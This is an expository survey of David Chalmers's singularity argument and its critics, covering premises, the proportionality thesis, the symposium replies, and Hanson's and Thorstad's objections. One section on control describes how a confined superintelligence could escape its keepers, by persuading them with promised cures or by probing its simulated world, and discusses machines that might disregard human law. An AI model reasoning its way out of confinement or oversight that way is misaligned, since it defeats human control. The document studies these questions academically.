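Speed and intelligence could each explode without the other, but Chalmers thinks they work well together. Suppose that within two years of its own working time a machine can produce another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that each successor can do the same. An infinite number of generations would then fit into four calendar years. The fiftieth would have to finish its work in about a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels some thirty meters. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite series. He argues only that speed and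 intelligence might increase to the limits of physics, and that human brains are unlikely to be near those limits. For the rest of the argument he stipulates that a system that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent.

### Definitions, dates and defeaters

Chalmers had already used the labels AI, AI+ and AI++ at the Summit, as the blog post *David Chalmers* records. In the paper, he defines each by a level of intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence of at least average human level. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

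The simplest version of the argument has two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Chalmers says that Good's reasoning supports the second of these, while the other needs independent support. He therefore splits the journey to AI+ into two stages and adds some qualifications:

1. Equivalence: AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
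3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods, so it also means within centuries, perhaps with one more century allowed. Earlier writers had predicted faster progress. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the young Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends, because he thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, by about 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat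 more than half.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, and so would a decision by people or machines to stop creating them. Chalmers takes care not to define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because his conclusion would then be the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

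Chalmers concedes that his definition is ambiguous about a shortage of resources, which could count either as an unfavorable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He says this won't matter much for his purposes, but it bears on the money and factories that Good left out. A machine might be able to design a superb chip but have no means of making it. If it has the capacity to create a better machine but lacks the right circumstances, Chalmers's premises can all be true, and a defeater has blocked the result. If it lacks the capacity, the amplification premise is false. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a later classification by the research group Forethought, separates explosions that need only better software from those that also need AI to improve chip technology, and from those that need it to improve chip production as well.

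### Reaching the human level

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be AI. He supports the first claim by pointing out that every organ appears to be a system of parts that interact according to laws. He bases the second on the assumption that one can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, and on the steady progress of biology and computing.

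Several well-known philosophers and scientists had argued that AI is impossible. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that nothing in his argument requires AI to be an ordinary computer. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could perhaps build a device that exploits the same processes. This reply supports the possibility of AI more than it supports the timetable, since nobody had any idea how to build such a device.

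John Searle and Ned Block had a different worry, that an emulation might behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behavior, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining opponents think that something nonphysical steers the brain and that engineers could never copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view, though he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness and doesn't consider the question settled.

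His other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to duplicate. Chalmers responds by rewording his starting claim to say that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck has to reject that claim. This clarifies the disagreement but does little to resolve it. By 2012 Chalmers had given the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain emulation to support the premise.

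Neither argument specifies how people will first succeed. Chalmers doubts that programmers will write an AI from scratch, but he does not rule out machine learning or artificial evolution. He also admits that every method had proved surprisingly hard, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis's joke that a year in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God. Each time, early optimism had given way to disappointment.

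### Getting past the human level

The case for the extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. If such a method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it and get AI+. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Writing programs, training a learning system and evolving programs by selection all look more promising, because people can usually improve a program or algorithm after it first works.

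Chalmers had said at the Summit that brain emulation is not clearly extendible. This creates some tension in the argument, because emulation gives the best reason to expect AI but the least reason to expect AI+. Chalmers answers that emulations would help people find an extendible method. People could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works. This is plausible, but it means that if AI comes through emulation, the extension premise depends on a prediction that further research will find an extendible method within decades.

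The definitions also leave a gap between AI, which need only match an average person, and AI+, which must be more intelligent than the most intelligent person. An extendible method yields more intelligent systems, but to get from AI to AI+, it has to keep working all the way from average human intelligence to beyond the highest.

An opponent of the premise could hold that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that the limit of what human designers can build happens to fall exactly at the human level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible. He also describes a route that starts with human enhancement instead of AI. People improve their own brains with drugs, genetics, surgery or implants, and the enhanced people then find further enhancements. He counts a brain with nonbiological components as artificial and measures AI+ against current human intelligence, so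 a sufficiently improved person with an implant would qualify. He expects this route to be only a first stage, because a biological core would limit how fast and how far the enhancements could go.

### From AI+ to AI++

For the amplification premise, Chalmers turns Good's argument into a proof by mathematical induction, which shows that something holds at the start of a series and that each case brings the next one with it. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. Let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. A later machine counts as the next member of the series only if the previous member created it and it is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. The proof then runs:

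1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If any AIₙ in the series exists, then, absent defeaters, an AIₙ₊₁ will exist.
3. If the series goes on without end, it eventually includes AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition, and Chalmers argues for step 2 as follows. AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than its creator, so it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. Since its creator could make AIₙ, AIₙ can make something significantly more intelligent than itself, and absent defeaters it will.

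Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a machine that scores 110. Then δ is 10, the next machine scores at least 120, the one after that 130, and so on. Whether step 3 holds depends on how far above human intelligence AI++ is. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Going from 100 to 10,000 takes 990 generations if each gains ten points, but 49 if each gains 10%.

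The argument now depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent machine is a correspondingly better designer of intelligent machines. Suppose humans at 100 can design a machine at 110. According to the thesis, that machine, being 10% more intelligent than its designers, can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, at 121, which can then design one at about 133. Chalmers also considers how the thesis could fail, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows both cases, with human intelligence set to 1.

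| Generation | The gain stays at 10% | The gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

When the gains halve, the series levels off about 21% above the human level, although every machine still designs a more intelligent one.

Chalmers's proof remains valid in the case shown in the right-hand column, because the definition of the series requires a minimum gain at each step. The second machine there improves by less than δ, so it does not count as AI₂. Chalmers pointed out in 2012 that someone who expects shrinking gains has a reason to reject a premise but has not found a mistake in the logic. This defends the proof fairly, but the premise still needs evidence.

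The paper offers little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers thinks that a 10% gain in ability would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs and so to gains of more than 10% in the next generation. He observes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs "nothing of importance". The example shows that small differences between designers can make a large difference to what they design. But the thesis is about the intelligence of the product, and Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing. Turing also drew on other people's mathematics and engineering, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from his greater intelligence.

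As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion. He also weakens what the proof requires. One type of system is enough, if people can build it and each system of that type can produce a better one for, say, 100 generations. The thesis need not hold for all possible systems or continue to infinity. In principle, the series could even begin with a system that is less intelligent than people but good at improving itself. Chalmers mentions the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines as a theoretical example that nobody had yet implemented.

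The induction does not involve time, so "soon after" needs separate support. Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain, which would shorten each generation. In the 10% example, even a century would allow only about two years for each of the 49 generations.

Chalmers himself raises a further problem with how intelligence is measured. If the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale. If the machines' scores of 110, 121 and 133 are replaced with their logarithms, the first machine is only about 2.1% above the human level, the second is about 2.0% above the first, and the percentages continue to fall. The same machines now show diminishing returns. Chalmers's answer is to allow only scales that fit people's intuitive judgments of intelligence well enough for "far beyond human" to mean what it appears to mean. That's reasonable,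 but those judgments come from comparing people and animals, and they may not help much in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10% more intelligent than another.

In 2012 Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

### The argument without intelligence

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that people and machines could be compared by it. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on it. This version requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that people can create systems with more G than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that increases when G increases enough. For instance, G might be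 programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If programmers can write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can do the same, then programming ability explodes and reasoning improves too.

The formal version assigns each system a positive number for how much G it has. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G among the systems that x can create. G amplifies itself, starting from people, if G′(people) is greater than G(people) and if the following holds for any two systems a and b in the series of ever more capable systems that starts with people, where a has more G than b:

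G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

This means that G′/G, the ratio of the G a system can create to its own G, never falls as G rises. If people can create a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability, that system can create one with at least 1.1 times its own, and so on. If there are no defeaters, G reaches any given level.

The link between G and H is much looser. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H there is some level of G high enough to guarantee it. That suffices if G can grow without limit, but he has already accepted that physics limits it. In practice, it matters how much G must grow to produce a given gain in H. He gives an example in which a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G. If G grows 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, rather than the 49 it would take if H grew in proportion to G. If it required a trillionfold gain in G, the proof would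 still be valid, but H might never increase much in practice.

In this version of the argument, the explosion could be limited to some abilities. People care about the ability to do science, build weapons, make peace or be happy, but most of these abilities do not amplify themselves. They will grow explosively only if they are linked to one that does. Chalmers thinks the case for such a link is stronger for science than for happiness, but he notes that the link can be indirect. A brilliant designer could be good at creating happy systems without being happy itself, so happiness could increase among the systems it creates if it chose to make happy ones.

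Dropping the word "intelligence" answers critics who think that intelligence is not one thing. It is a weaker answer to those who doubt that intelligence can be measured, because the proof relies on ratios, such as one system having 1.1 times the programming ability of another. The choice of scale can still decide whether such a ratio holds up.

### What might prevent an explosion

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity" and considers obstacles to each part. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious threat to self-amplification. Intelligence could also have an upper limit close to the human level, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just arrived at such a limit. People might also fall short of the takeoff point. If designers with an intelligence of 100 could never build anything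 above 95, the proportionality thesis could be true and there would still be no explosion, since each machine would design a worse one. Chalmers replies that the earlier arguments for AI and AI+ suggest that people are past this point, at least in programming, so his reply depends on those arguments.

Another possibility is that human-like minds are a local maximum, so that every small change makes them worse even though much better minds are possible. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes it less likely that no small change would improve them. Designers can also go straight to a very different design that looks good, without passing through small changes.

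Chalmers regards it as an open question how closely various abilities correlate, but he suspects that enough of them will correlate to make any explosion interesting.

Chalmers takes obstacles to manifestation more seriously, because intelligent systems might be able to create better ones and not do it. War or a technological accident could stop progress. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or other resources, though he expects enough energy for many generations of AI+. People might also decide not to create AI+, or governments might try to prevent it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

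AI+ might also choose not to create a successor, if it is intelligent enough to see that doing so is not in its interest. This is the worry in the science fiction story that Good discussed. A defender of the argument could reply that a single AI+ that badly wants to create greater ones is enough. Chalmers accepts this if that machine comes first, but says that other AI+ systems may keep a later one under control. He concludes that the most likely defeaters concern motivation rather than ability, and that it is far from obvious there will be any. He also concludes that people should take the possibility of a singularity very seriously.

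### Where the question of control went

Chalmers leaves out Good's docility condition when he quotes the passage, but he later writes about ten pages on control. He asks what the designers should do beforehand about the machine's internal workings and its contact with the outside world, whereas Good had relied on the machine's own advice. Chalmers warns that financial, intellectual or military competition may lead people to ignore all such precautions.

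One option is a machine that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. Chalmers thinks this might be a useful first step but would not last, because somebody would eventually create machines with human-like autonomy, if only by emulating brains. He therefore concentrates on what the machines value. Emulated or enhanced humans would start with human values, whose faults are at least familiar, so he would prefer this kind of AI to come first, if possible.

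Other machines would need designers to give them good values, such as concern for human survival and well-being, and obedience to human commands. But a machine that valued fulfilling human wishes might do so by changing what people wish for, and a machine that directly valued the same things as people might compete with them for those things. If a powerful machine cared about scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run. Programmers might write values directly into some machines, but if they used machine learning or artificial evolution, they could only reward or select for the behavior they wanted. He finds evolution especially worrying because creatures that evolved to maximize their own reproduction are unlikely to defer to another species.

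Chalmers refers readers to "Creating Friendly AI", a book-length web document by the Singularity Institute, for a much longer treatment. He also discusses Yudkowsky's proposal to build AI with a proof that it and all its successors will always have certain benign values. Chalmers thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI to come about this way, but treats the proposal as an ideal to aim for.

Chalmers suggests slowing the process by making the first machines strongly averse to creating further machines, so that people have time to study each generation before they allow the next. In the terms of his argument, this aversion is a defeater that people install deliberately. He calls the result a "cautious intelligence explosion" and says it is very far from foolproof.

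All of this assumes that an extremely intelligent machine could have any values, a view that Chalmers associates with David Hume. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion might lead to a morality explosion. Designers would then find it harder to set the values of later machines, which might reject those values as irrational, but the machines' own values might be better. Chalmers leans toward Hume's view but is not certain.

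Chalmers is more pessimistic about confinement in the paper than he was in the Summit talk. He says that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless, for much the same reason Reynolds gave in response to Wood's report. A superintelligence that could talk to its keepers and wanted to leave would get out, perhaps by describing all the diseases it could cure. Even without conversation, it could study human texts or look for quirks in its world that revealed something about its designers. He still recommends simulated worlds for the early stages, when the machines would be less able to escape. An explosion inside a simulation might be limited by the computer that ran it, which he thinks may not be a bad thing. If the machines turned out badly, he would slow the simulation down rather than switch it off, because switching it off would be a form of genocide if they were conscious.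 People could gradually allow machines that turned out well to communicate, act in the physical world and rewrite their own code.

Chalmers thinks that even without a proof that good values will last through every generation, people should first do their best to ensure that the earliest AI+ systems have them, and then leave those systems to work out how to pass them on. This advice is close to Good's condition, since both men would rely on the machines for help with the hardest part of the problem.

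## Academic objections to Chalmers's version and the replies

### The AAAI panel

In 2009, the year Chalmers spoke at the Summit, a panel of leading AI researchers reported that it doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had convened the panel in 2008 to address the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties about the long-term future of AI. The panelists discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar, California, at the end of February 2009.

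Their cochairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), summarized the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They describe an intelligence explosion as computers designing computers more intelligent than themselves, which is Good's mechanism, though they do not name him. They report "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group that discussed these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

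Horvitz and Selman do not give the explanation themselves. They come nearest to it when they remark that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect Good's first machine to arrive late, but it has no bearing on what the machine would do once it existed. The panel was less dismissive than the word "skepticism" suggests. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish different kinds, which they thought would help people judge how likely each was.

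The panel thought futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. Two of Chalmers's commentators later made similar complaints. The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important subjects, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to discuss people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment.

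### The symposium

Chalmers had written out his premises so that skeptics would have to say which one they rejected. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 contributions on his paper, and he could see how well this had worked. He and the guest editor, Uziel Awret, had discussed the idea for the collection at a party at the end of the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference.

Awret's *Introduction* (2012) opens the symposium with Good's argument, but under a name he had not given it. It says that Good predicted a "technological singularity", and then quotes his passage without the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

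By Chalmers's rough count, four contributions wholeheartedly expected a singularity, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and seven were thoroughly skeptical. These 25 exclude an article by the philosopher Richard Brown, which is mainly about consciousness. Only three of the seven thoroughly skeptical contributions engaged with the premises in detail, so Chalmers judged that his plan had only partly succeeded.

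### Objections to the steps Chalmers added

Good supposed that an ultraintelligent machine existed and asked what would follow. Chalmers also argued that people would build AI and then AI+, and many of the objections concern these earlier steps. If these objections are right, Good's machine may never exist, but his argument about what would follow from it could still be correct.

Several contributors thought that intelligence was more than information processing. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers replied that he had not equated the two in his argument. Anyone who prefers to can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout, and engineers can give a machine a body and put it among other intelligent systems.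 But with that substitution, the proportionality thesis must hold for understanding, so a machine that understands more must be correspondingly better at creating machines that understand.

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied with estimates that he admitted were not science. He expected people to be able to simulate individual cells and their connections by the end of the century, and he allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and one more for the body and its surroundings.

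Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem for Chalmers's argument from evolution. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will live on a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, or that engineers could reproduce it.

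Shulman and Bostrom also looked for ways to rescue the argument. One is to favor hypotheses on which more observers exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Another is to look at animals such as octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from that of humans. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so octopuses are better evidence than humans of how easily intelligence evolves. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to both ideas, but this problem and the one about complexity led him to rely mainly on brain emulation.

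McDermott attacked the step from AI to AI+, which depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needs only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+, and that he expected the machines to find new methods after that.

McDermott (2012) also offered a mathematical version of the objection, maintaining in *Theorem (informal statement)* that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. For example, checking that a route through 200 towns is shorter than 5,000 kilometers is easy, but finding such a route may be very hard.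 Most experts think that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody had settled the question by December 2026.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute replied in a chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays published in 2012. They agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but thought that McDermott had set too high a standard. His formal version requires each improved program to quickly solve every solvable problem in one of the hardest classes in NP, up to a size that grows with each improvement. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to outperform humans by a wide margin. For example, a program can plan routes far better than any person without always finding the shortest one.

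Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted this reply, but the reply does not answer McDermott's more practical question of whether any known method is extendible enough. On that question, Muehlhauser relied on Chalmers, who explained how little extension the argument needs but did not identify a method sure to provide it.

### Objections that also apply to Good

McDermott also pointed out that if the gains shrink fast enough from one machine to the next, the series approaches a limit. This objection is stronger against Good than against Chalmers, because Chalmers's definition includes a minimum gain that keeps his proof valid, while Good's paragraph has no such minimum.

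According to Awret, the engineer Igor Aleksander also expected diminishing returns and thought it much harder than Chalmers imagined to design a machine that designs as well as its maker. Chalmers replies to a different part of Aleksander's argument, the claim that designers would first need complete knowledge of themselves. He says they could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory later.

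Chalmers had no proof that AI++ was possible. His fallback was a large gain in speed, which he illustrated by imagining a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so even with hundreds of artificial geniuses, each would have to think about 158 million times as fast as a person. If their speed doubled every two years, reaching that speed would take about 54 years. This fits Chalmers's timetable of decades, but it depends on hardware improving steadily throughout.

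#### The superteacher

A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley parodied Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone taught to surpass every existing teacher, and argued that because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would then unquestionably be a "teaching explosion".

Chalmers thought the superteacher objection was one of the most interesting responses he had seen. He suggested that people may not be able to teach a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better. The brain's limited capacity could also lead to diminishing returns. A defender of Good can reply that machines are different, since engineers can give them more memory and faster parts.

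That is a reasonable reply, but it implies that Good's reasoning is not enough by itself. The parody follows his paragraph almost clause by clause, yet few people would expect a teaching explosion. Any difference between the two arguments must come from facts about machines and how people design them, which Good's paragraph does not supply.

#### Machines of a higher kind

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that one of Chalmers's premises must be false. Mathematicians can describe imaginary machines that solve problems no ordinary computer could solve, even with unlimited time and memory. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord held that an ordinary computer can never create such a machine, so a series of machines that begins with ordinary AI can never reach AI++.

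Chalmers's best reply is that AI++ does not have to use a different class of computation. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence, and for all Bringsjord has shown, ordinary computation could account for all of them and for intelligence well beyond Einstein's. The reply also works for Good's argument, because by "better" he never meant a different class of computation.

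Chalmers adds that the mathematics covers only what a computer can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, a machine that can handle physical objects might build a device that uses those processes.

Bringsjord also argued that people belong to the more powerful class and AI does not, so AI can never reach the human level. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that people belong to that class. Bringsjord's argument would rule out Good's first machine, but it does not affect Good's claim about what such a machine could do.

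#### What it would mean for intelligence to explode

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) largely agreed with Chalmers but thought Chalmers had avoided saying what intelligence is. Hutter imagined a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world. If people use extra computing power to speed up everything in that world equally, its inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If people use it to add more inhabitants, no individual becomes faster or cleverer. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter did not think this was certain.

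Human observers would not necessarily see an intelligence explosion either. The programs would soon be too fast to follow, and they would have good reason to compress their information, which would look like random noise if perfectly compressed. Hutter therefore asked in what sense intelligence has exploded if nobody inside or outside the virtual world experiences it.

Chalmers was more optimistic that an intelligence explosion would be noticed. He thought some processes would probably not speed up, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with those, and that better algorithms would make a difference that speed alone would not. People outside might see some effects before they lost track, or they might die. He agreed that it is hard to separate speed from intelligence and suggested that people could decide which improvements to count.

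Hutter's other question was whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player exists and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no real computer could follow it by searching every line to the end of the game. Suppose perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and that the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. As t approaches 1, the programs approach perfection without any explosion. But one could measure the same programs on another scale, where I is the original score:

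new score = 1/(1 − I)

| Original score | New score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

On the new scale, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, though the programs play exactly as before. Hutter thought the original scale was more plausible for chess, so the infinity would not be a real explosion.

Hutter was less sure about the real world. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned this into a score between 0 and 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, his mathematical ideal, which no computer can fully implement. Machines could still far surpass people if people are near the bottom of the scale, even though a maximum score seems to make an explosion impossible. He thought people were probably a long way from the top but could not rule out that they were already close.

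Hutter's questions apply to Good at least as much as to Chalmers, since Good offered no scale for intelligence. An upper limit on intelligence would not refute Good, because he never said the explosion would go on forever, but the limit would have to be far above human intelligence.

*The Singularity, Again* records an objection by the philosopher Ned Block, who suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode. A machine could then improve one trick without improving the rest. Chalmers has a version of the argument, absent from Good's paragraph, that does not rely on the notion of intelligence. It partly answers Block because it needs only one ability that amplifies itself and is linked to something people care about.

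### Hanson and ordinary growth

Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, accepted Chalmers's conclusion but thought it was too weak to be interesting. He argued that civilization was already heading for superintelligence, even without machines designing machines. At many mental tasks, he thought, people today are as far beyond their ancestors of 100,000 years ago as those ancestors were beyond a mouse.

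Hanson's main evidence was that growth has sped up. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people foraged and about every thousand years once they farmed. The industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years. If the next change brought a similar acceleration, the economy would double every few months or faster. He also pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade in rich countries.

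Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. At three points a decade, IQ would rise by only 90 points in 300 years, which might lead to AI+ but not to AI++. The large increase in civilization's abilities that Hanson described had taken 100,000 years, and Chalmers said that Hanson gave no argument for expecting another within centuries. This seems a little harsh, because the two earlier accelerations give some reason to expect another, though two cases are not much to base a forecast on and do not explain what would cause the next one. The cause might be machines that design better machines, in which case Hanson would need something like Good's argument to support his forecast.

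Chalmers's long timetable also helps Hanson. Chalmers allowed centuries so that objections about complexity would weaken his premises less, but a longer period lets ordinary growth achieve more without an intelligence explosion.

Hanson's more lasting objection concerns which abilities to measure. He thought those of a whole civilization mattered more than those of any one person or machine, since curing diseases and ending poverty depend on the whole civilization. The objection also applies to Good, who had compared his machine only with individual people.

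Hanson treated conflict between people and machines as a familiar conflict between generations. Older people could save for retirement and pay younger ones, including machines, to stay loyal to their values, with the law enforcing the contracts. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer AI+, or that AI+ would have much reason to respect human law. If the machines' values were not close enough to human ones, he thought, Hanson's evidence about people would not apply. Designers would therefore still have to worry about the machines' values, even with such contracts.

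### Loosemore and Goertzel's defense

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who both worked on designs for human-level AI, defended Good's conclusion in *Singularity Hypotheses*. An earlier web version, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), assumes a machine that understands its own design and is good enough at research to work in an AI laboratory. Loosemore and Goertzel count the explosion as starting when this machine "turns up for work". They then consider whether anything would stop the machine from becoming 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person, and answer seven objections, most of them from a list by Anders Sandberg.

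They don't expect money to be an obstacle, since companies and governments would compete to fund such a machine. If its software proved too complicated to improve, the machine could develop faster hardware instead. Neurons exchange signals about once every millisecond, so a machine built like a brain could run much faster before the speed of light or the capacity of its connections limited it. They also dismiss the possibility that human intelligence requires quantum computing, and think that even if it did, the explosion would only be delayed while people built the hardware.

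They take two other objections more seriously. One is that if the first machine needed a supercomputer, people could perhaps make hundreds of copies within a couple of years but not a million, so the explosion would start slowly. The other is that physical experiments might take time however clever the experimenter is. They reply that people who run laboratories complain about the cost and shortage of scientists, not about how long experiments take, so more intelligence should speed up research. This suggests that research is some way from the limit set by the speed of experiments, but it doesn't show that research could go a thousand times faster before reaching it.

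Loosemore and Goertzel fill some of the largest gaps in Good's paragraph, especially the ones about money and copies. But several of their answers rely on faster hardware, and Chalmers had stipulated that running faster does not make a system more intelligent. In his terms, they make a better case for a speed explosion than for an intelligence explosion. They would not think this mattered much, since a thousand years of science in one year would still transform the world.

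In "Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable," Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answer seven objections one at a time. If each objection had only a 10% chance of stopping the explosion, independent of the others, the explosion would have about a 48% chance of getting past all seven. For their title to be right, the individual risks must be smaller than 10% or overlap.

### Thorstad on growth

Philosophers continued to discuss the argument after the symposium. In the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the argument's assumptions about growth "implausible". In the version published online in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, Thorstad instead called them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

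Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond that level. Thorstad therefore directly challenges Good's explosion, whereas many earlier critics had doubted that the machine needed to start it would exist.

Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence and offers four further reasons for doubt. The first is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but the productivity of the research behind the doubling fell by a factor of eighteen.

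The chip figures can also support the other side. If transistor numbers doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period. Spread evenly over them, an eighteenfold increase in research effort means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. People supplied that effort by spending more and hiring more researchers. If machines did the research, and each doubling improved their output by more than 14%, they could keep up with the growing difficulty. The objection therefore has to show both that ideas become harder to find and that the machines would improve too slowly to compensate.

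Thorstad's next reason, bottlenecks, is a stronger reply to this. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Better chips require mines, factories and power stations, and a delay in any of these could hold up the rest. Bottlenecks are harder for Loosemore and Goertzel to answer than any single item on their list, because their argument requires every important part of the process to speed up. Physical limits are a related reason, since the smallest parts of a transistor are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

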